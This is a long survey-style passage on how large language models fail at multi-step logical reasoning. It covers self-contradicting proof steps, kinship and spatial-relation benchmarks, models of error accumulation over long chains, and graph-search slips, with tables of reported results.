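Many of the wrong steps in the harder proofs are surprisingly elementary. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote that A15 follows from "A16 or A15". When the researchers showed it this inference alone, it answered that A15 does not follow and gave a counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. It consistently answered correctly when they repeated the question.

They then tested nine of the strongest models in the same way. They took one wrong inference from each proof that contained any and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 of these steps and gave suitable counterexamples. On average, each model rated the difficulty of its own errors below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

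Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this *epistemic instability* and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index. If f is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects when asked about it separately, then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6.

The index is 1 if the model rejects none of the steps it wrote and 0 if every proof contains a step that it rejects. The logarithm makes the first few contradictions count more than later ones. If a model writes ten proofs and rejects a step in two of them, f is 0.2 and the index is 1 − log 2 / log 6, or about 0.61. By comparison, 1 − f would be 0.8.

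| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, of 300 | Share | ESI | Proofs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 | 72% |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 | 37% |
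| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 | 33% |

The share of proofs in which a model contradicts itself is more informative than the index, which is easy to misread. GPT-5.2 contradicts itself in 19% of its proofs, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou treat the index as a probability and put the chance at nearly 40%. They also write that more than half of these models are more likely than not to contradict themselves in a given proof, but only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are.

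A high score does not require good proofs, either. o3 ranked third despite solving only 22% of the problems, because an empty proof has no steps to reject. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou counted only incorrect proofs, the index fell to 0.38 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's incorrect proofs were more likely than GPT-5.2's to contain a step that the model itself would reject.

### Why a model writes a step that it rejects

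The simplest explanation is that the model can apply the rule but does not do so reliably in the middle of a long argument. If so, teaching it that A15 does not follow from "A16 or A15" would be pointless, because it already gets this right when asked about it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the failure to the design of transformers. An ordinary program can call a function that uses only the inputs it is given, but a transformer computes each new piece of text from everything before it, so irrelevant material can interfere.

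Chance alone doesn't seem to explain these errors. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model might occasionally write a bad step anywhere and then answer correctly on a second attempt. But the nine models made logical errors on between 0.9% and 4% of their proof lines. At those rates, they would be expected to misjudge about 26 of the 928 separate questions, but they misjudged none.

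Asking a model whether a conclusion follows is itself a hint, because the model will look for a reason why it might not. Some models reject almost anything they are asked to check. DeepSeek-V3, which was not among the nine, rejected all 247 of the correct proofs in the harder checking task. The test of the 928 steps included no valid steps, so it doesn't measure how often the nine models would have rejected those too. But the counterexamples make indiscriminate rejection unlikely, because a valid step has no counterexample.

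The separate question also helps the model by spelling out the formulas. In a long proof, a step may cite a premise by its number, and the model has to recall what that premise states. Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and premise 16, which is "if A4 then A10". Premise 15, "if not A4 then not A10", would have made the step valid, so Gemini may have reasoned correctly and cited the wrong number. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that such mix-ups could explain some errors but not others, such as deriving A10 from A8 and "A8 or A10".

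A model that has found no proof may also write the step it needs without justification. GPT-5's unsupported derivation of A seems to be an example. The bad step then results from a global failure, and removing it would leave a gap the model cannot fill.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because asking about a step in isolation simultaneously shortens the context, spells out the formulas and directs all the model's effort to one inference. A better test would ask about the step while leaving it in its proof. The harder checking task comes close, although its proofs came from a theorem prover and not from the models. GPT-5 located the error in 60% of the 53 deliberately spoiled proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88%. Evidently, some models can miss a faulty step in a long proof even when asked to check for it.

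Earlier steps can also help a model. In the study of Program Trace Prompting, the model did better on steps within a trace than on the same steps alone. Those traces were mostly short and their steps followed a set method, so the earlier lines probably served as useful examples. In ProofGrid's harder problems, by contrast, the earlier lines are mostly formulas irrelevant to the current step.

Whatever the cause, the result suggests that a model would probably catch many of its own errors by checking its steps one at a time in separate queries. A proof checker can also check the steps, without relying on the model's judgement.

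### Seventeen million lines without a wrong step

The models tested on ProofGrid had to write each proof without a checker's help. GPT-5.2 made 0.92 logical errors per 100 lines. At that rate, a 100-line proof has about a 40% chance of containing no logical errors, and a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 156,000.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Claude is surely more reliable now than the models in ProofGrid, but no realistic error rate would let a model write that much without a mistake. A person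 or program has to find and replace the bad steps, and a checker makes this possible by identifying each one exactly.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof as correct and lists four conditions that had to hold, one of which concerns the individual steps. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Dozens of people also confirmed that the code compiles.

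The other two conditions concern what the code proves. Experts had to confirm that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers then put that statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Without these checks, 17 million lines of valid steps could have proved something else, just as the wrong-question trace about Ann's family correctly answered a question about Bea.

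A formal proof thus makes structural failures much easier to detect. If every step passes the checker and the last line is the right statement, the proof is complete and reaches the right conclusion, even if it includes unnecessary steps. People have to judge only whether that statement means what they intended. But a checker cannot supply a missing idea. It would have rejected GPT-5's derivation of A every time without showing how to prove A.

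## Kinship and other relations combined over several steps

Family trees can show whether a model mistakes a grandmother for an aunt, which ProofGrid's problems cannot, because they contain only letters and equations. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on families of 10, 20 and 40 people. The models were told only who was whose mother, father, son or daughter. From this they had to work out who had a sister, or who was whose grandson, aunt or paternal great-aunt. Two further tasks used graphs of 10, 20 and 40 points, where the models had to work out which points could be reached from which others, and the fewest steps needed.

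The definition of a grandson is

Grandson(x, y) if ∃z (Son(z, y) ∧ (Son(x, z) ∨ Daughter(x, z))),

where Son(x, y) means that y is x's son, and ∨ means "or". In one example, P0 and P1 have a son, P4, and a daughter, P9. P9 and P2 have three sons, P3, P7 and P8, and a daughter, P5. To show that P3 is P0's grandson, let z be P9: P3 is P9's son, and P9 is P0's daughter. P5 doesn't qualify because she is nobody's son. P0 and P1 therefore have three grandsons each.

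The model has to answer with a matrix, a table of ones and zeros with a row and a column for each person. Here the correct matrix has six ones and 94 zeros. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's ones that are right) with recall (the share of the correct ones that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that found P0's grandsons but missed P1's would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If the same matrix were one column too narrow, the model would score zero.

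| Task | R1, 10 | R1, 20 | R1, 40 | V3, 10 | V3, 20 | V3, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 0.803 | 0.975 | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.590 |
| Grandson | 0.778 | 0.921 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Aunt | 0.980 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Paternal great-aunt | 0.390 | 0.367 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Graph: can reach | 0.743 | 0.432 | 0.103 | 0.561 | 0.153 | 0.070 |
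| Graph: shortest route | 0.969 | 0.446 | 0.201 | 0.491 | 0.243 | 0.238 |

Each figure is an average over 100 problems. GPT-4o did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or somewhat worse on most tasks.

### Failing to finish and failing to infer

DeepSeek-R1's score on grandsons fell from 0.921 to 0.000, probably because it almost stopped returning usable matrices rather than because its reasoning collapsed. Finding a grandson takes two hops in a family of any size. A model that had begun to make mistakes would still find some grandsons, whereas an average of 0.000 means that almost none counted in 100 families. The matrix grows from 400 entries at 20 people to 1,600 at 40, and any answer with invalid formatting or the wrong dimensions scores zero. When So and colleagues looked at failed runs, they found reasoning that broke off and matrices that were incomplete or malformed. They name token limits,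 which cap how much text a model can process and write, as the main cause, but they don't count how many failures these limits explain.

The sister task is a useful control because it also takes two facts per inference, but its answer has only one entry per person. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.893 on it with 40 people, so it could evidently read and reason about a family of that size.

The graph tasks complicate this a little. They also require a matrix of 1,600 entries, and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on both, so it must have finished some of them. DeepSeek-V3, which writes much less before answering, slightly outscored it on shortest routes at that size, which is consistent with DeepSeek-R1 running short of space. But DeepSeek-V3 began failing on grandsons at 20 people, a size at which it could produce at least some usable matrices for the graph tasks, so its trouble with grandsons was probably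 not just a failure to finish.

If a trace's steps are valid but it stops before reaching an answer, the failure is structural. Asking the model for a list of grandsons instead of a matrix would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the answer format.

Scores for paternal great-aunts were low even with 10 people, so they need a different explanation. The published definition of a paternal great-aunt is a sister of either grandfather. In ordinary English, she is an aunt of one's father, meaning a sister of either of his parents. If the prompt only names the relation, as the grandson prompt does, a model that reasoned perfectly might score only about 0.5. However, the published formulas may not match the answer key. Taken literally, the formula for sisters implies that only women can have a sister, and DeepSeek-R1 could hardly have scored 0.975 if the key followed that formula.

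The researchers also annotated one of DeepSeek-R1's traces, for the 10-person family above. The model lists all 24 facts, works out each person's parents and children, and checks them several times. At one point it wrongly calls P9's list of children "conflicting". It states its plan, to look for the sons of each person's children, only about halfway through. It then goes through the family person by person, and later does so again.

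So and colleagues infer from the late plan that the reasoning may not be entirely sound. That seems too strong, because collecting parents and children first is a sensible way to start and the grandsons the model lists are correct. The repetition matters more, because it is manageable with 10 people but could easily use up the available space with 40.

Models also make errors on small families. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test with 11 people, ten stated relations and no chain longer than five steps. Every model gave some answers that contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each conflict was wrong. Because this evidence comes only from answers, the mistakes could have come from misreading the facts, reversing a relation, or combining relations incorrectly.

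### The same families in invented words

One way to separate these operations is to change one and leave the others alone. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, wrote 500 small kinship problems in two versions. The familiar version might give the facts that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, followed by the question of what Julia is to Eric. The other version defines nuk(x, y) as "x is a parent of y" and wug(x, y) as "x and y are siblings", then gives the facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both versions require combining the same relations, and the answer to both is "aunt".

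Four models first answered with no visible reasoning. Pashby also ran them with reasoning budgets of up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Familiar words, answer only | Invented words, answer only | Familiar words, 512 tokens | Invented words, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
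| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

All four models did worse with invented words, by between 5.4 and 35.6 percentage points. Some of the smaller Qwen's errors were only in labelling, such as answering "grandchild" where the accepted answers specify a sex. Counting only answers from the accepted list, it still scored 82% with familiar words and 57% with invented ones. Qwen3.8-Max's gap came mostly from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434 problems, it got 428 right in one version and 422 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

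A model that could not combine two relations would fail both versions, so the gap must come from the other steps: looking up the definitions, keeping track of which name comes first, and turning the result back into an English word. Given room to reason, the models nearly closed the gap, perhaps by translating the facts into English first. But with only 32 tokens for reasoning, all four did worse on invented words than with reasoning switched off.

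The English word at the end may matter more than expected. In a follow-up with irrelevant people added to each family, Gemma 4 31B scored 56.4% on the invented version. Listing the 15 permitted answers in the prompt raised its score to 91.6%, with the facts and definitions unchanged. The list might have helped the model choose a word or prompted it to think in kinship terms from the start. Either way, the model could do most of the reading and combining that the task required.

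One problem shows how hard it is to diagnose an error from an answer. It states that Adam and Kevin are married and that Iris is Kevin's parent, then asks what Adam is to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the problem used familiar words. When it used invented words, three answered "husband" and Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law". Adam is Kevin's husband, so the three models may have answered what Adam is to Kevin, or they may have used one fact and stopped. "Brother-in-law" looks like a mistake in combining the relations, and Pashby treats it as one, but Gemma may instead have misread the definition and then reasoned correctly, because the answer would be right if Iris were Kevin's sibling.

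### Replacing the model's rules

The opposite approach is to leave the reading to the model and take over the combining. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, did this on CLUTRR, the benchmark of short family stories, with chains of 2 to 10 hops. They compared three arrangements:

- *Own reasoning*: the model writes a chain of thought and answers.
- *Rules combine*: the model only lists the facts in the story. A program finds a path between the two people and combines the relations along it, using a table of rules such as "a mother's father is a grandfather".
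- *Rules repair*: the model writes a chain of thought. A program checks each inferred step against the table, corrects a wrong one and has the model continue from there.

Popper, a rule-learning program, derived the table of kinship rules from the models' own traces. Chen and Ma then checked it against the correct rules from CLUTRR and added any that were missing, so the program in effect had the benchmark's official rules.

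| Model and arrangement | 2–3 hops | 4–5 hops | 6–7 hops | 8–10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, own reasoning | 89.2% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, rules combine | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4, rules repair | 92.6% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, own reasoning | 57.0% | 43.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rules combine | 75.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rules repair | 73.2% | 72.8% | 67.4% | 61.9% |

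In the second arrangement, GPT-5.4 still fails on about 30% of the longest chains, compared with 40% when it reasons unaided. If combining relations were the only difficulty, it would score close to 100%, so the remaining failures should be errors in picking out the facts or linking them up. A 4% chance of losing or misreading each fact would be enough to explain them, since GPT-5.4 would then get all the facts in a nine-hop chain right only 69% of the time.

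But this comparison exaggerates how badly the model reads. A model reasoning in prose can sometimes get past a missing fact, but a program can't. With repairs GPT-5.4 reached 75%, so it must have had the necessary facts at least that often, unless some of its correct answers were lucky. The repairs added 15 points, which is a rough estimate of how much the faulty steps had lowered accuracy. That estimate may be too high, since the model also gets a second attempt at everything after the repair. Having it rewrite the same part without a correction would have shown how much of the gain came from the second attempt.

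Because the program reads traces, Chen and Ma could also classify the wrong steps it found. Suppose Mildred is Gerald's daughter and Tom's mother, and the question is how Gerald is related to Tom. The model first has to reverse "daughter" to conclude that Gerald is Mildred's father. It can then combine "father" and "mother" to get "grandfather". If it doesn't reverse the relation, it combines "daughter" and "mother" and gets "sister", since a daughter of Tom's mother is his sister.

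This kind of slip made up 75% of GPT-5.4's faulty steps and 78% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Combining the right two relations but getting the wrong result accounted for only 16% and 4%. In the three small models, wrong combinations were the most common error, at 43% to 49%. Invented facts made up at most 2% for any model. The stronger models' errors thus seem to come mainly from mixing up who is related to whom in which direction, rather than from using the wrong kinship rules. The exact shares are less certain, because the program has to infer each relation's direction from the model's prose and could make mistakes.

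CLUTRR's answers also depend on conventions, such as whether a father's wife is taken to be a mother or a stepmother. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 47% of the questions allow a reading that involves step-relatives or in-laws. Some of the combinations marked wrong may therefore be reasonable. On 264 questions, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 44.7% when it could reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and 89.0% when it was also given the benchmark's rules. In another comparison, apparently with a prompt that required an answer, it scored 91.7% without the rules. It could evidently guess most of the conventions but often didn't rely on them, which is defensible because the facts alone don't settle such questions. Chen and Ma required an answer from a fixed list, so the ambiguity probably lowered their strongest models' scores much less.

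As a check on the reading errors, Jwa and colleagues also had a program apply the rules directly to CLUTRR's facts, so that no model had to extract them from a story. The program got 99.2% of the answers right, so wrong labels can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so much worse in the "rules combine" arrangement.

Seven open models that answered without reasoning first averaged 53.0% when given every fact in a story. They averaged 56.3% when given only the facts needed for the answer, in order, so irrelevant facts were not their main problem. Shuffling the necessary facts lowered their scores by 5 to 25 points. Arranging facts into a chain is a separate task from reading and combining them.

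### When one chain is not enough

A kinship question can usually be answered by following one chain of facts. In *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) used problems about regions of space and intervals of time in which a single chain often only narrows down the possibilities. For example, if region *a* touches region *b* from outside, and *b* partly overlaps region *c*, then *a* may be apart from *c*, touch it from outside, partly overlap it, or lie inside it. If a second chain shows that *a* either partly overlaps *c* or contains it, then the answer is partial overlap, because it is the only relation that both chains allow.

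The prompt included the complete table of rules and stated the facts in a numerical code, so the model didn't have to understand a story or remember any rules. This makes the task a fairly direct test of combining relations.

On spatial problems with a single nine-hop path, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini answered 90% correctly. It answered 48% correctly with two nine-hop paths and 30% with three. On problems about time, the figures were 78%, 44% and 30%. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, but the drop from one path to two is far too large to be due to chance. The number of paths mattered more than their length, since two five-hop paths (68% on the spatial problems) were harder than one nine-hop path.

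These figures are based on o3-mini's answers because its full reasoning is hidden. Khalid and colleagues could read the traces of two smaller reasoning models, and counted that these models usually found only a small fraction of the paths in each problem. Rameshkumar and colleagues noticed something similar in graph searches, where DeepSeek-R1 overlooked stated connections. A trace that follows one path correctly and ignores the others may contain no wrong step, but it is still a structural failure if the model then picks one of several remaining possibilities. Khalid and colleagues also read summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, which suggested the same kind of failure. But the two smaller models mostly scored no better than chance, so their traces are weak evidence about how a stronger model fails.

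Some of o3-mini's successes also needed little reasoning. If every relation on a path is "equal to" except one, that one is the answer, and the other paths don't matter. All the reasoning models did better on problems with such a path, so the scores probably overstate their ability to combine several paths.

### Recurring errors in different models

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests problems in which the model must consider many items together. In one task, the model receives DNA sequences and an evolutionary tree, and must name all the organisms that share a DNA pattern without having inherited it from a common ancestor. On average, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were right 35% of the time when there were four such organisms and 1% when there were 25.

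The researchers attribute the fall to the number of things that a model has to keep in mind at once. The scoring alone may explain it, because an answer counts only if the whole set is correct. If a model had a 77% chance of classifying each organism correctly, it would get four right 35% of the time and 25 right well under 1% of the time. A chemistry task gives better evidence that having more items does not in itself make a problem harder. The model had to decide whether all the molecules in a list have the same formula, which it can do by checking them one at a time. Average accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50.

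The REL researchers also read the models' outputs on the DNA task and found patterns in the errors. Claude often identified the relevant organisms early on but later concluded that there were none. Gemini tended to name only some of the group. GPT-5.2 favoured higher-numbered organisms regardless of the evidence, and sometimes discussed irrelevant properties of the DNA. These answers would all get the same score, but they seem to need different remedies. Gemini needs to search more thoroughly, and Claude needs to keep the organisms it has already found. The researchers give no counts, so it's unclear how consistent these patterns are.

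Claude had a similar problem with number grids, where the model must find the rule behind the rows and fill in a missing entry. It would consider several possible rules and keep going back over them until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude could then almost always work out the missing number. On two related grid tasks, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved Claude's accuracy by only 1.6 and 3.2 points.

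## Long chains: accumulated slips or a sudden collapse

Models usually do worse as a problem takes more steps. This would happen even if every step were equally reliable, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong. Some researchers argue that reasoning also collapses abruptly once a problem is hard enough. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they can produce similar accuracy curves.

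### What a constant rate of slips predicts

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and any slip makes the answer wrong, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ.

Many logic problems have three possible answers (true, false or uncertain), so a model that has slipped can still guess. If it guesses at random, its accuracy is

1/3 + (2/3) pⁿ,

which never falls below a third.

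| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.99, three answers | p = 0.999 | p = 0.999, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 74% | 95% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 58% | 90% | 94% |
| 500 | 1% | 34% | 61% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 33% | 37% | 58% |

If we plot success against the number of steps for p = 0.99, the curve slopes down from the start and gradually levels off, with no sudden drop. On a logarithmic axis, the same model scores 99%, 90%, 37% and 0% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, which looks like a plateau followed by a collapse. Plotting success against a difficulty score can have the same effect if the number of steps grows much faster than the score.

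If the slip rate per step is constant, accuracy falls to 10% at about 22 times the number of steps at which it was 90%. This ratio is ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 whatever the slip rate, and it doesn't depend on how the axis is drawn. If accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over a much narrower range, slips must be more common in longer problems.

There is some evidence that slips become more likely at each step as chains get longer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests chains of equivalences, in which a is equivalent to b, b to c, and so on. Reasoning models' error rate rose from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. The paper attributes this to errors multiplying along the chain, but if the chance of a slip were the same at every step, errors this rare should grow roughly in proportion to depth, to about 0.09%.

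*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models a slip rate that rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each step. Even if the rate started at zero, a model would complete 10 steps 95% of the time, 50 steps 27% of the time, and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. Its success would fall from 90% to 10% over a fivefold increase in length, compared with a 22-fold increase if the slip rate were constant.

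A rising slip rate can have several causes, and they call for different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Independent slips | New errors are as common late in a chain as early, and as common after a mistake as after correct steps |
| Dependent slips | New errors are more common after a mistake, and become rarer if someone corrects the earlier steps |
| Loss of strategy | Beyond a certain size, the model abandons a method that would have worked, for example by guessing, even if every earlier step is right |

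A long text might also make every step harder, whether or not it contains slips. To separate this effect from slips that depend on earlier ones, an experimenter has to compare texts of the same length with and without slips.

### Does logical reasoning have phase transitions?

The strongest claim of sudden collapse in formal logic comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*. They argue that accuracy stays fairly stable as problems get more complex and then drops abruptly, as water freezes at a critical temperature. Their measure of complexity, LoCM, is

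LoCM = √(Σ ω(o) · freq(o) + 2h),

where freq(o) is the number of times the logical operator o appears in the problem, ω(o) is its weight, and h is the number of hops. "And" and "or" have a weight of 1, negation and the quantifiers 2, "if … then" and "if and only if" 3, and exclusive "or" 3.5.

In the two-hop problem, Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores and all carnivores are mammals. The problem has two quantifiers (4 points), two conditionals (6) and two hops (4), so its score is √14, or about 3.7. Each further hop of this kind adds 7 points under the square root. An eight-hop version scores about 7.5, so a chain four times as long gets only twice the score.

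Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek families on problems with three possible answers, sorted by score into nine bins. For each model, they marked one or two *critical intervals* in which accuracy drops sharply. The versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters each have two such intervals, while those with 1 and 27 billion have one. They report that accuracy beyond the last interval approaches one third, the level expected from guessing.

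We can roughly check whether a constant rate of slips would produce such curves. If the bins are equally wide and the number of chances to slip is proportional to the total under the square root, accuracy in bin b should be about 1/3 + (2/3)e^(−kb²), where k depends on the model. The table compares the reported accuracies of three models with the best-fitting curve of this form for each.

| Bin | Qwen2.5-7B, reported | Constant slips | GPT-4.1 Mini, reported | Constant slips | Qwen3-14B, reported | Constant slips |
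|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 85% | 87% | 91% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 3 | 75% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| 4 | 60% | 61% | 83% | 82% | 84% | 77% |
| 5 | 54% | 50% | 70% | 74% | 79% | 68% |
| 6 | 37% | 43% | 70% | 66% | 70% | 60% |
| 7 | 39% | 38% | 59% | 58% | 46% | 52% |
| 8 | 37% | 35% | 54% | 52% | 32% | 46% |
| 9 | 33% | 34% | 44% | 46% | 34% | 41% |

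A curve that assumes a constant chance of a slip at each step matches the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Mini to within about five percentage points in every bin. Most of the other models also decline gradually. Qwen3-14B gives the strongest evidence of a collapse, because its accuracy was still 70% in the sixth bin and fell to 32% in the eighth, a faster drop than the fitted curve allows. The fit depends on an assumption about the bins, so it doesn't prove that slips are independent, though most of the models' results are consistent with independence.

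The way Zhang and colleagues built the measure also makes steepness hard to interpret. They searched for the weights whose scores correlated best with model accuracy, and chose the square root partly because it correlated slightly better than the untransformed total (−0.399 against −0.391). If slips occurred at a constant rate, accuracy plotted against the untransformed total would fall fastest at the start. The square root stretches out the easy end, which turns the same decline into a plateau followed by a drop. Their definition of a critical interval also sets no minimum steepness, and almost any uneven decline has a stretch steeper than the rest.

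Another of their results does count against a constant slip rate. On about the least complex third of the scale, asking Qwen2.5-7B for a chain of thought raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 75.5%, which is roughly what halving the slip rate would do, allowing for guesses. The same halving should have raised accuracy on the most complex problems from 38.6% to just over 50%, but accuracy rose only to 39.4%. Written steps barely helped there, which would make sense if the model no longer had a workable method to write down. Slips that depend on one another could have the same effect, and accuracy figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

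### When one step is many inferences

The constant-slip formula fits some tasks much better than others, even for the same model. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted it to accuracy on problems of 5 to 50 steps. On a task that involves tracking the values of seven variables through a series of updates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98% at 5 steps and 55% at 50, close to the 94% and 52% that its fitted p of 0.987 predicts.

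In another task, each step adds an alliance or rivalry among ten agents, and the model has to work out every relation that follows. Claude scored 35% at 5 steps and 5% at 10. Its fitted p of 0.863 predicts 48% and 23%, so the formula describes this decline badly. The fitted value is probably too high because Claude also got a few of the longest problems right, where the formula predicts almost no successes. Some of those answers were probably lucky, since 56% of Claude's correct answers in this task followed a trace that had already gone wrong.

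Chapra and colleagues see the early collapse as a distinct kind of difficulty, since one misclassified relation can corrupt all the relations derived from it. A simpler factor is that each of their "steps" contains many inferences. A single new alliance can change the inferred relations between several pairs of agents, so a model could be very reliable on each inference and still get most updates wrong.

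Some inferences within a problem may also be more error-prone than others, a difference that a single value of p averages out. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) sorted Qwen2.5's errors by type and found that a few types became much more common as the number of hops grew, while the rest changed little.

### Missed connections in long searches

Long graph searches show more closely how one slip can ruin a chain. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave models a shuffled list of numbered arrows and asked for a full path between two points. On an older benchmark, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but those graphs had an average lookahead of less than two. The new graphs had lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2 to 16 branches leaving the starting point.

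Accuracy dropped steeply at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, or at shorter ones when there were more branches, and then fell to zero. The researchers could afford to test OpenAI's o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found about 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

A modest slip rate could produce most of this apparent collapse. If a model had a 1% chance of overlooking each arrow it needed, it would find 37% of 100-arrow paths, 13% of 200-arrow paths and under 1% of 500-arrow paths.

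Rameshkumar and colleagues also removed the branches, leaving a single chain of arrows to follow. Models stayed accurate to greater depths on these chains but still failed at large depths. When the prompt listed the arrows in path order, however, all the models were nearly perfect. They could evidently write out a long path, so the difficulty was finding the next arrow in a shuffled list. A longer list probably makes each lookup less reliable. If so, the slip rate rises with the size of the graph, even though one slip does not cause another.

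The researchers checked whether the models had reached the length limit, as seems to have happened on large family trees. R1 and o3-mini rarely did, and they wrote less on the largest graphs than on medium-sized ones. This could mean that they abandoned the search, which would be a loss of strategy. But a search that misses an arrow also tends to end early, so a short trace could have either cause.

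Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of R1's reasoning traces on graphs with three branches and lookaheads of at least 300 to see what had gone wrong. In 20 of them R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, and in the other 20 it gave a wrong path.

| Error | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| Type I: overlooks an arrow partway through the search | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Type II: overlooks an arrow leaving the start, and so a whole branch | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
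| Type III: invents an arrow | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The columns add up to more than 20 because a trace can contain several errors. Eleven of the wrong paths involved both overlooking an arrow partway through and inventing one. It makes sense that these errors occur together, because a model that has missed the real route can reach the goal only by making up an arrow.

A small graph illustrates the most common failure. The arrows are 5→4, 4→1, 5→3, 3→6 and 2→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The answer is 5→3→6. A model that overlooks 5→3 will go from 5 to 4 and from 4 to 1, reach a dead end, and report that there is no path. Both moves follow arrows in the list, but they explore a part of the graph that doesn't contain the goal. In R1's traces, the search after such an omission could be far longer and just as orderly, and extra care on that branch would not have helped.

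This failure can count as localised or structural, depending on what the model writes. In one trace, R1 found a single arrow leaving point 220 and added, "That's the only one with 220 as the start." That statement is false, so the failure is localised. If R1 had followed the arrow without comment, every move would have been valid, and only the conclusion that no path existed would have been unsupported.

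These traces favour slips over a loss of strategy, since R1 usually kept searching sensibly after its mistake. But the sample is small and comes from one model on graphs where it nearly always failed. Similar counts from smaller graphs would show whether R1 overlooked arrows more often as the list grew.

### Inherited errors

Rameshkumar and colleagues compare the missed arrows to an older idea, the propagation error. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, introduced it in a study of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and an optimisation problem. They represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results, in which every result is computed from its "parents". An incorrect result, or a correct one reached incorrectly, could then have one of three faults:

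- *Local error*: the parents are right but the computation is wrong.
- *Propagation error*: the computation is right but at least one parent is wrong.
- *Restoration error*: the result is right although the computation is wrong.

The first two closely match the native and accumulation errors of Mukherjee and colleagues. The missed arrows fit less well, because a propagation error passes on a false value, whereas R1's later moves were mostly true but useless.

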